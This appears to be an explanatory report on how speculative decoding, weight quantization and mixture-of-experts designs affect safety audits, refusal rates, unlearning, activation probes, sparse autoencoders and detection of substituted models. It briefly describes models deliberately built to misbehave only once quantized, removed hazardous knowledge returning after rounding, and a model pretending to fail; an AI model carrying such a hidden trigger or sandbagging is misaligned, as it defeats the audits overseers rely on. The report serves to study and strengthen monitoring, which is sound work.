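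A developer can replace a separate draft model with *multi-token prediction heads*, small output layers that use the main model's own activations to guess tokens further ahead. The main model then checks these guesses in the usual way. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey, reports tests of Medusa, which uses such heads. Compared with ordinary decoding on one set of tasks, the open model Vicuna-33B ran 2.22 times as fast with Medusa and 1.79 times as fast with a separate draft model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model together with a module that predicts an extra token and can be used for drafting.

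### What an inspector loses

The exact version of speculative decoding does not change the probability of any possible text, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought should catch the same share of misconduct over many runs.

Using a probe with speculative decoding takes some extra engineering. Each accepted token passes through all the layers of the main model, so the activations the probe needs still exist. But the same pass also produces activations for rejected drafts, and the logging software has to drop those, or the probe will score words that never appeared in the answer. Scores also arrive several tokens at a time, so a safeguard meant to stop the model mid-sentence has to hold back a few tokens until the probe has scored them. Incidents are also harder to replay, because the server uses random numbers differently than in ordinary decoding, and the same seed can produce a different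 text from the same distribution.

The guarantee no longer holds if the provider relaxes the acceptance rule. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version with a *lenience* factor *l* between 0 and 1, in which the server accepts a draft with probability min(1, *p*/(*l·q*)). In their translation test, lowering *l* from 1 to 0.1 raised the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. In the example with the three colours, *l* = 0.5 would make the server accept every draft, so the customer would get the small model's distribution under the main model's name.

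Lenience can make a token at most 1/*l* times as likely as it would be under the main model, so with *l* = 0.1 a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can rise to at most 1 in 100. There is no similar limit on how rare a token can become. If the main model usually begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal and the small model rarely does, a lenient server may refuse less often than the main model did in its audit. To detect this, the auditor would have to test the two models together at the lenience setting that customers get.

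Researchers are still developing lossy variants. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) proposes one that needs no training, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several others with relaxed checks. A customer who reads only that a provider uses "speculative decoding" can't tell whether the output is exact.

### Rounding the weights

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. To quantize the weights in the simplest way, called *round-to-nearest*, a program divides each weight by a step size and stores the nearest whole number. When the model runs, the chip multiplies that number by the step size again. A signed 4-bit number can go up to 7 and a signed 8-bit number up to 127, so the step is the largest weight divided by 7 or by 127. Here are four weights, the largest of which is 0.70:

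| Original weight | Stored in 8 bits | Restored | Stored in 4 bits | Restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.33 | 60 | 0.331 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −0.12 | −22 | −0.121 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.0 |

Rounding to 8 bits causes tiny errors, but at 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero. One very large weight would make the step between representable values coarse for all the others, so practical formats compute a separate step for each small group of weights. A common 4-bit format stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, so it actually uses 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights then takes 39 gigabytes, compared with 70 at 8 bits and 140 at 16. On a chip with the H100's memory bandwidth, reading the weights once takes 42 milliseconds at 16 bits, 21 at 8 bits and 12 at 4.5.

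More careful methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it hasn't rounded yet, while AWQ protects the most important weights, which it identifies from the activations. People who run models on their own computers often use the program llama.cpp, whose quantization formats have names such as Q4_K_M. Providers can also quantize the activations or the KV cache.

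Some developers choose low precision from the start. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, and OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The low-precision version of such a model is the original, so auditors can test exactly what people will download. The problem arises when someone rounds the weights after the audit. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that this is normal for models on phones and laptops. A third party often makes the 4-bit copy with a single command, and usually people check only its capability.

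### Refusals after quantization

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, and several groups have measured whether they still refuse after quantization. The early evidence was mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a developer can skip the safety tests if a quantized model still writes good answers. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six open models with up to about 7 billion weights. In 7 of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The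 largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ. The llama.cpp formats did much better at moderate precision. For example, none of the Q4_K_M copies changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to an AI judge.

Kaya ran a more controlled experiment on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya inserted the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model went on to give harmful content. Qwen2.5-3B did so in 18.0 percent of cases at full precision and 24.2 percent at 4 bits, as judged by another model. Human labels showed a larger shift of 19 points, but with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B did not change in this test. In another test, with 400 *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Llama complied less often at 4 bits than at full precision (34.8 percent of cases versus 45.0). It also refused more harmless requests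 that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Any change to the weights, even a harmless one, alters some answers. Kaya's 8-bit copies had nearly the same refusal rates as the originals, but in the first test the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of the prompts. A few examples where a quantized model misbehaves and the original doesn't are therefore no evidence of damage. Detecting damage requires comparing rates over many prompts.

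Kaya then tested whether the shifts came from the size of the rounding errors or from their pattern. Random errors of the same size moved the models by a few points in either direction, with an average near zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and halving them still lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. The shifts therefore came from the pattern, which explains why two formats with the same number of bits can behave differently and why Q4_K_M did not change either model's refusals.

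The two studies found opposite effects in the same base model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 to 23 points less often after GPTQ or AWQ, while Kaya's 4-bit copy became more cautious. Both results can be right because the prompts and rounding methods differed. But an auditor who had read only one study would have predicted the wrong direction for the other, so each quantized copy needs its own test. Neither study included much larger models, so it is unknown how far this applies to them.

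Researchers have also built models that behave well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes them, so an audit that finds no problems in the full-precision model doesn't rule out deliberate sabotage.

### Removed knowledge can come back

Developers sometimes try to remove something from a trained model, such as a copyrighted book, private data or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining without the material is expensive, so they adjust the weights until the model can no longer reproduce it, a process called *unlearning*. The adjustments have to be small, or the model loses other abilities.

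Rounding can erase small adjustments to a model's weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. With the paper's formula, the 4-bit step is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 6, that weight is 0 in the 4-bit copies of both the original and the unlearned model. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.6, so the rounded values still differ.

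They tested this on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then unlearned them. Across the methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization they kept 83 percent. The results with one method on the novels show how it went. The scores measure how closely the model continues passages from the books:

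| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The control in the last row, a model that never saw the novels, doesn't produce them at 4 bits either, so the text isn't coming from quantization. The unlearned model still contained most of the text, and the tests at full precision failed to detect it. GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same result as simple rounding.

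Later methods are better at keeping removed knowledge from returning after quantization. Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes to a few selected parts of the model. With the method in the table, this kept the score at 16.4 after 4-bit quantization, but the model also lost more of the related knowledge it was supposed to keep. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) starts from the same explanation, that a 4-bit step is about 16 times as large as an 8-bit one. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where nearby values also fail to recall the material, so that the rounded model fails to recall it too. On the novels, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reached a memorization score of 0.87 at 4 bits, compared with 94 for the original model, but some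 of the knowledge from the news articles returned. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removed hazardous knowledge stayed removed at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4.

Unlearning can therefore survive quantization, but developers have to design and test for it. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can quantize them.

### Do the inspection tools survive?

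Probes mostly keep working after a model is changed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models to recognize harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models and measured each probe's *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

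In 840 cases with models quantized to 8 or 4 bits, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent, and it never fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for failure. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrow task) caused drops of at least 0.05 far more often, in about 43 percent of cases, and in 54 percent when the fine-tuned model also ran at 4 bits. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired every damaged probe by realigning the changed model's activations with those of the original, without new labelled examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a different remedy, using probes that measure how an activation relates to a fixed set of reference examples. These probes were more robust to both quantization and fine-tuning than ordinary probes.

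A probe can still work on a quantized model after the model's behavior has changed. In Kadadekar's quantized models, the activation direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same as in the originals (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in copies that had largely stopped refusing. An inspector who relied on that measurement alone would have missed the change.

Sparse autoencoders are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and applied it to quantized copies of that model. A feature counted as surviving if its activity on the same text correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original model, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

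| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Damaged features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but nearly a fifth of its features no longer matched the original's. Weaker features were less likely to match. At 6 bits, 92 percent of features in the top quarter by peak activity still matched, compared with only 5 percent in the bottom quarter.

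These figures probably overstate the damage in real products at 4 bits. Duan used simple rounding with one step size for each whole row of weights, and few providers would sell a model whose perplexity rises by 46 percent. The results at 6 and 7 bits are harder to dismiss. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reached a milder conclusion, that an autoencoder trained on the original model still worked on a compressed one with a slight loss. But they compressed the models by deleting half the weights, not by rounding them, and they mostly measured the autoencoder's overall performance. An autoencoder can rebuild the activations fairly well even when many individual features have become less distinct.

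The contrast with probes makes sense because a probe adds up evidence from thousands of activations to make one yes-or-no decision, and most examples lie well away from the boundary. But an autoencoder has to get each of 16,384 features right, including many faint ones. The safest way to explain a mechanism in a quantized model is to examine that model directly, and perhaps to train a new autoencoder on it.

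### The same prompt, different text

Two runs with identical weights can give different answers to the same prompt. This often happens even at *temperature* 0, a setting that should make answers repeatable because the server always picks the most probable token.

The cause is that a chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine with three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into blocks, and it may split them differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU returns identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. The main cause of the variation,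 according to a passage Simon Willison quotes from that work, is that batch size changes with the load on the server, so a user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

*The Unseen Variable*, an article about the same work, reports that the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted this approach.

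In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how batch size and numerical precision affect probes, using three open models and batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different token by the twentieth position in 25 percent of cases. With 32-bit numbers it never did. When probes read the prompt, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their classifications changed between runs with different batch sizes or precisions. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 percent changed, nearly all of them in cases where the text itself had changed. The rate was 12.9 percent where the text had changed and 0.15 percent where it had not.

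So the probe is stable, but it may be reading a different answer. About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, and overall accuracy hardly moved, so a test that reports only accuracy would miss the problem. Khatri used easy tasks (spam and film reviews), and a probe for rare misconduct would probably have more cases near the decision boundary. If a model did something dangerous, rerunning the prompt later may not reproduce it. Investigators therefore need the text the model actually wrote, which they can feed back through the model to recover the activations.

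### Which model is answering?

Companies that sell access to the same open model may run it with different precisions, sampling settings and serving software, or make mistakes in setting it up. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who compared answers from commercial services offering Llama models with answers from the published weights and found that a third of the services deviated. Bugs and lower precision can also make answers differ, so this doesn't show that a third were cheating. The cause matters less to an auditor, because in each case the published weights are not a reliable guide to what customers get.

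Outsiders who can only send prompts have to compare answers statistically. Comparing single answers is useless because answers from honest servers vary too. Gao and colleagues collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then test whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain. *One Token Is Enough* uses one-word answers, which are cheaper to collect. When asked for a random number, language models produce some numbers more often than others, and this pattern differs from model to model, so the distribution of answers can serve as a fingerprint.

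Telling two different models apart is fairly easy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a system that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy from eight prompts. Recognizing a quantized copy of the *same* model is much harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests this on a very small Qwen model, with a 4-bit copy in place of the 16-bit original. If a service secretly sends a share ε of its requests to the copy, and each answer from the copy gives it away with probability *r*, the number of prompts an auditor needs is

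ln(1/δ) / (ε·*r*)

where δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor is willing to accept. With prompts that have many about equally likely answers, *r* was 0.42. To catch a service that diverts one request in ten, with δ at 5 percent, the auditor needs about 72 prompts. With prompts that have one obvious answer, *r* fell to 0.06, barely above the rate of false alarms, and the test stopped working.

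An auditor also has to avoid accusing honest providers, so *API-TAIL* (2026) treats the many legitimate ways of serving a model as part of the baseline. The method adjusts for differences in temperature, counts the answers that are still unusually improbable, and compares that count with those from a range of honest setups. But if the baseline includes 4-bit copies as legitimate, a service can pass the test and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the model the auditors examined.

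*One Token Is Enough* also describes work by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that comparing outputs isn't enough to catch subtle substitutions and argued for *hardware attestation*, in which the chip issues a signed statement of what it is running. Aun and colleagues designed a simpler aid, a billing record that stores, for each request, the model, its configuration and roughly how many other requests shared the batch. They intended it for settling invoices, but it holds much of what an investigator would need to recreate the conditions of a request. Unlike a signed statement from the chip, the record relies on the provider to fill it in truthfully.

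## Mixture-of-experts models

A developer normally has to decide on a *mixture of experts* (MoE) before training, whereas a provider can add speculative decoding or quantization to a finished model. In an MoE model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called *experts*. The model can therefore hold far more weights than it uses for any one token. The weights it uses for a token are its *active parameters*.

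### How a layer chooses its experts

Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a *feed-forward network*, which processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's activations by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called *neurons*, applies a simple function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. An MoE layer has *N* such networks, the experts, and a *router* that chooses among them. Attention and the KV cache are unchanged.

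For each token, the layer does the following:

1. The router multiplies the token's activations *x* by its own small matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total.
3. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest probabilities. Many models then rescale these so that they add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs:

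*y* = sum over the chosen experts of *g_i · E_i(x)*

Here *E_i(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *g_i* is its share from step 3. With four experts and *k* = 2, the numbers might look like this:

| Expert | Router score | Probability | Share in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The chip doesn't have to fetch or multiply the weights of C and D for this token. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so the next token may use C or D. Some models also have *shared experts*, which process all tokens.

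Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out. Developers therefore often add a *load-balancing* penalty during training. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard version:

penalty = α · *N* · (sum over all experts of *f_i · P_i*)

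where *f_i* is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, *P_i* is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. Suppose each token goes to one of 128 experts. If all experts get equal shares, the penalty is 0.01. If one expert gets everything, it is 1.28. Balance also matters in serving, since a chip that holds a popular expert would keep the others waiting.

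### What DeepSeek-V3 saves

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for each token. The table compares it with two hypothetical dense models on H100 chips, assuming one byte per weight and not counting the caches.

| | Dense, 37 billion | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense, 671 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per token | 74 billion | 74 billion | 1,342 billion |
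| Memory for the weights | 37 GB | 671 GB | 671 GB |
| Weights read per step, one user | 37 GB | 37 GB | 671 GB |
| Weights read per step, large batch | 37 GB | up to 671 GB | 671 GB |
| Users needed to keep the arithmetic units busy | 300 | 5,400 | 300 |

For a single user, V3 reads only as many weights and does only as much arithmetic as the small dense model. In a batch, however, different tokens use different experts. If each token uses 8 of a layer's 128 experts, and the selections are even and independent, 16 tokens need 64 percent of the experts and 64 tokens need 98 percent. The server then reads nearly all the weights in every step, while each expert processes only a small part of the batch. V3 therefore needs about 18 times as many users as a dense model before arithmetic becomes the limit.

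The model also needs many chips. Its weights alone fill nine H100s, and the caches for thousands of users need more memory. Providers usually put different experts on different chips, so every MoE layer has to send each token's activations to the chips that hold that token's experts and then collect the results.

*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) estimates what limits the speed of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion weights, 22 billion of them active. The estimate assumes the model is spread over 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with two experts per layer on each chip. Each expert must process about 1,400 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed, and this requires a batch of about 22,700 tokens. Services that must answer quickly give each expert only a few hundred tokens, so memory is the limit. With very large batches, the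 network becomes the bottleneck, and moving tokens between chips takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic.

Both estimates are rough because they count a full byte for each 4-bit weight and only one of an expert's three weight matrices. Counting half a byte would lower the first threshold to about 430 tokens, and counting all three matrices would lower the second ratio to about three, but both bottlenecks would remain.

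### A design optimised for bytes and operations

Elango and colleagues at Nvidia proposed LatentMoE in January 2026 to relieve both bottlenecks. In their summary, *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, they state the aim as a question: "How much accuracy do we get per byte moved and per FLOP spent"? (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Their five design principles cover memory, network traffic and accuracy, but not inspection.

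LatentMoE compresses the activations sent to the routed experts. In a test model with 95 billion weights, each token's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers. One matrix shortens the list to 1,024 numbers before it goes to the routed experts, and another restores its length afterwards. The router and the shared experts still use the full list. The compression reduces each routed expert's matrices, and the traffic to that expert, to a quarter of their original size.

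The developer can then spend these savings on more experts. The test model went from 128 experts per layer to 512, and from 6 per token to 24, which brought the cost back to roughly its old level. A cheaper version had 512 experts but still used 6 per token. After training on 300 billion tokens, the scores in percent were:

| | Standard MoE | LatentMoE, 6 of 512 | LatentMoE, 24 of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
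| Active parameters | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 8.4 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 29.3 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Code | 40.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Common sense | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 |

The gains are clear on exam questions and small elsewhere. In speed tests of another model on two H100 GPUs, the version with more active experts ran between 12 percent slower and 4 percent faster than a standard MoE, depending on the number of users.

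Nvidia's larger figure, a speedup of 1.24 to 3.46 times, comes from a simulation. It compares a LatentMoE version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, with a standard version given 350 billion extra weights to match the LatentMoE version's accuracy. The speedup therefore depends on the number of extra weights needed, which Nvidia estimated from the exam scores of much smaller dense models.

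Nvidia adopted the design for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. *Revisiting Efficiency–Accuracy Scaling in Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, the conference version of the paper, describes the Nemotron 3 models as publicly released.

### Which models are mixtures of experts

Developers who publish a model's weights also reveal how many experts it has and how many it uses per token. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE from the French company Mistral, uses 2 of 8 experts per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, its successor in the Qwen3.5 series uses 8 of 256, and Qwen3-Coder-Next uses 10 of 512. Across these models, the share of experts used per token has fallen from 25 percent to 2 percent. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also mixtures of experts.

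Companies that keep their weights private disclose little about their models' design. Chaudhari and colleagues, citing Google, list Gemini as an MoE, but outsiders generally can't find out how many experts a closed model has or how many it uses. Research on inspecting MoEs therefore relies on open models, mostly small ones.

### Do experts keep features apart?

The usual explanation for why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things is *superposition*. A model has more features to represent than neurons, so several features share the same neurons. This works because most features are rare. If a neuron responds to both French recipes and tax law, the two seldom appear in the same sentence, so the model can usually tell them apart, but a researcher looking at that neuron has more difficulty doing so.

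Routing might reduce the problem, because features in different experts don't share neurons and so can't interfere with each other. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this in toy models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then try to restore them. One model was dense, and the others divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a model had, the fewer features shared each number. But the dense model restored the features more accurately at every setting, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Superposition is useful to a model, so avoiding it can reduce accuracy. The researchers are unsure whether their results apply to real language models.

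In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on records of chess games. Because the true state of the board is known, they could score how well it can be reconstructed from the models' neurons. A dense model scored 0.61, and an ordinary MoE with 2 of 8 experts active scored 0.73. Their own MoE-X, which is built for interpretability and has few neurons active at a time, scored 0.84. Two other MoE designs, Monet and PEER, scored between 0.43 and 0.53, worse than the dense model, so using experts doesn't by itself improve the score.

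The comparison is confounded because Yang and colleagues matched the models by active parameters, which gave the ordinary MoE four times as many neurons in total as the dense model. In a separate test, they found that widening a dense model also made its neurons easier to interpret. Some of the MoE's advantage may therefore come from having more neurons, regardless of how it selects them.

The broadest evidence from real language models comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of program code, in 12 models, and let each probe read only 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has probably not spread that concept over many. Probes on MoE experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while those on dense models did much worse with one.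 Probes did better on OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters, than on a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. They did less well on Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than on models with sparser routing.

However, the test favours mixtures of experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert in any layer, so an MoE offered many more candidates than a dense model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens sent to it by the router, which had therefore done part of the sorting. The results show that easily read neurons exist somewhere in these models, but a monitor has to deal with every token and every expert.

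### What an expert does

If each expert had one recognisable job, a researcher could explain a layer by listing 128 jobs instead of untangling many thousands of neurons. Herbst and colleagues tried this by asking a language model to describe each expert in one sentence, based on the 20 passages in which that expert had its strongest effect. A second model then used the description to pick out passages in which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another handled the provinces and counties of Iran.

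They also checked 30 experts on newly written sentences. An expert whose description fitted a sentence was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. The router left an expert out in 80 percent of cases when the sentence was written for a different one. But descriptions based on the cases where an expert responds most strongly can miss whatever else it does.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, looked at more of each expert's work. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because an MoE layer adds up the outputs of its experts, each feature's activity splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus a constant:

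activity of a feature = sum over the chosen experts of *g_i* · (*w · E_i(x)*) + *c*

where *w* is the list of weights the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. In the middle layer of the three, the top expert supplied on average 51 percent of a feature's activity, although the router's largest share averaged only 23 percent. Depending on the layer, one or two experts were the main source of 85 to 93 percent of all features.

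Many experts specialized in narrow subjects. For one expert, 87 percent of the explanations of its dominant features concerned Java programming, compared with 2 percent in a random sample from the other experts. Zhuo and colleagues grouped the 128 experts in that layer into eleven domains, including 28 experts in computing, 20 in mathematics and reasoning, and 21 in form, such as punctuation. However, Expert 72 handled both algorithms and physical fitness.

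Lasy and colleagues think experts typically handle a mixture of unrelated subjects. They used sparse autoencoders on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and sorted the explanations of all features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were a random assortment. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so experts have some theme but cover many subjects.

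They offer two explanations. An expert can handle unrelated subjects with little confusion because they rarely occur together, which is superposition at a larger scale. Load balancing, which developers adopted for efficiency, may add to the effect. If a training batch contains mostly legal text, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread that text over all the experts. No expert can then specialise in law, which makes the experts harder to describe.

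The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Zhuo and colleagues studied what an expert adds to the layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose it. An expert could receive many kinds of tokens but make a large contribution only for some. The studies also used different models, so a difference in training could explain part of the disagreement. A short label for an expert gives an inspector a useful first guess, but it can't rule out that the expert does other things.

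### The router's choices as evidence

A server can record the router's choices in little space. Dense models have no equivalent of these choices. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 experts in each of its 48 layers. At 7 bits per choice, recording every choice takes 336 bytes per token. Recording the activations after every layer would take almost 200,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that recovered 91 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages from the expert selections alone. They conclude that providers should protect routing records as carefully as the text itself. This result isn't much help to a monitor that already has the text, because the monitor needs information that the text leaves out, such as whether the model is pretending to fail. None of these studies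 tried to detect misconduct from routing.

Routing is also hard to interpret, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router only multiplies the activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts, but tokens with different activations can also go to the same experts. To understand the routing, a researcher has to understand the activations, which was already the difficulty in inspecting the model.

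One study compared which experts were most active on solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60 percent of these experts, about the same overlap as between one model's solutions to two different problems. The style of the model that wrote the text apparently influenced which experts were active at least as much as the mathematics did.

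The experts a model uses can also depend on whether it is reading a prompt or answering it. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon, but its choices diverged once it began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues also tested the model with only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those most active on a single paragraph. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but it rose substantially once the texts included answers. An inspector who recorded routing only during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, could dismiss experts that the model needs for its answers.

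A simpler use of the router's probabilities looks promising: they might help a monitor notice unusual input. The probabilities became more even when Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words of a text, though scrambled text is an easy test.

### Larger models, partial tools

The work of inspecting an MoE doesn't always grow in proportion to its total size. A common kind of sparse autoencoder reads the activations, a list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next, and its size depends on the length of that list. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released such autoencoders for every layer of seven models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights, but its list has 2,048 numbers, as does that of a dense Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Both models got autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. But for the two MoEs among the seven, the team also released versions four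 times as wide to capture finer features. Zhuo and colleagues used about eight times as many features as these wider versions.

Total size matters more when a researcher wants to run the model or study each expert separately. The computer has to hold all the weights in memory, even if each token uses few of them. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 and other very large models because they lacked the memory and computing power. An expert in a layer that uses 8 of 128 processes on average one token in 16. A tool for that expert therefore needs about 16 times as much text to collect the same number of examples, and more if the expert is rarely used.

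Mixture-of-experts models also make circuit analysis harder, because a circuit found on one prompt may pass through experts that the next prompt doesn't use. A layer that picks 8 of 128 experts can combine them in about 1.4 trillion ways. Each circuit may still be fairly compact. An appendix to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced circuits for 23 short prompts in two Qwen mixtures of experts. A few experts in each layer had most of the influence, but single experts seemed to serve several unrelated features. In some layers, the analysis assigned no influence to the routed experts, which could be a fault in the method. The researchers inspected only a handful of these circuits by hand and call the results preliminary.

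### Written reasoning is unaffected

An MoE changes how easily people can explain a model's mechanism, but it doesn't directly affect whether the model must write its reasoning down. The experts in a layer work in parallel, so the layer still performs one step, like a dense layer. An MoE can therefore take as many dependent steps without writing as a dense model with the same number of layers.

Developers could spend the money they save on extra layers, which would raise that limit, but adding experts does not make the model deeper.

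## State-space and hybrid models

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic, but its KV cache is as large as an ordinary transformer's. The cache is often the bigger problem for agents, because everything they read stays in the context and a long session can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

In *GateSight* (2026), an Nvidia H200 had room for only 4 users of a model with 27 billion weights when each user had 260,000 tokens of text, and it generated 34 tokens a second in total. Keeping only a tenth of each user's cache made room for 41 users and raised the total to 350 tokens a second, with no change in each user's speed.

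### Smaller caches and fewer reads

Designers can compress the cache, read less of it or replace it. DeepSeek-V3 compresses it using *multi-head latent attention*, which stores one short list of numbers per token. Each head rebuilds its keys and values from that list. Compression shrinks the cache by a constant factor, so twice as much text still takes twice as much memory.

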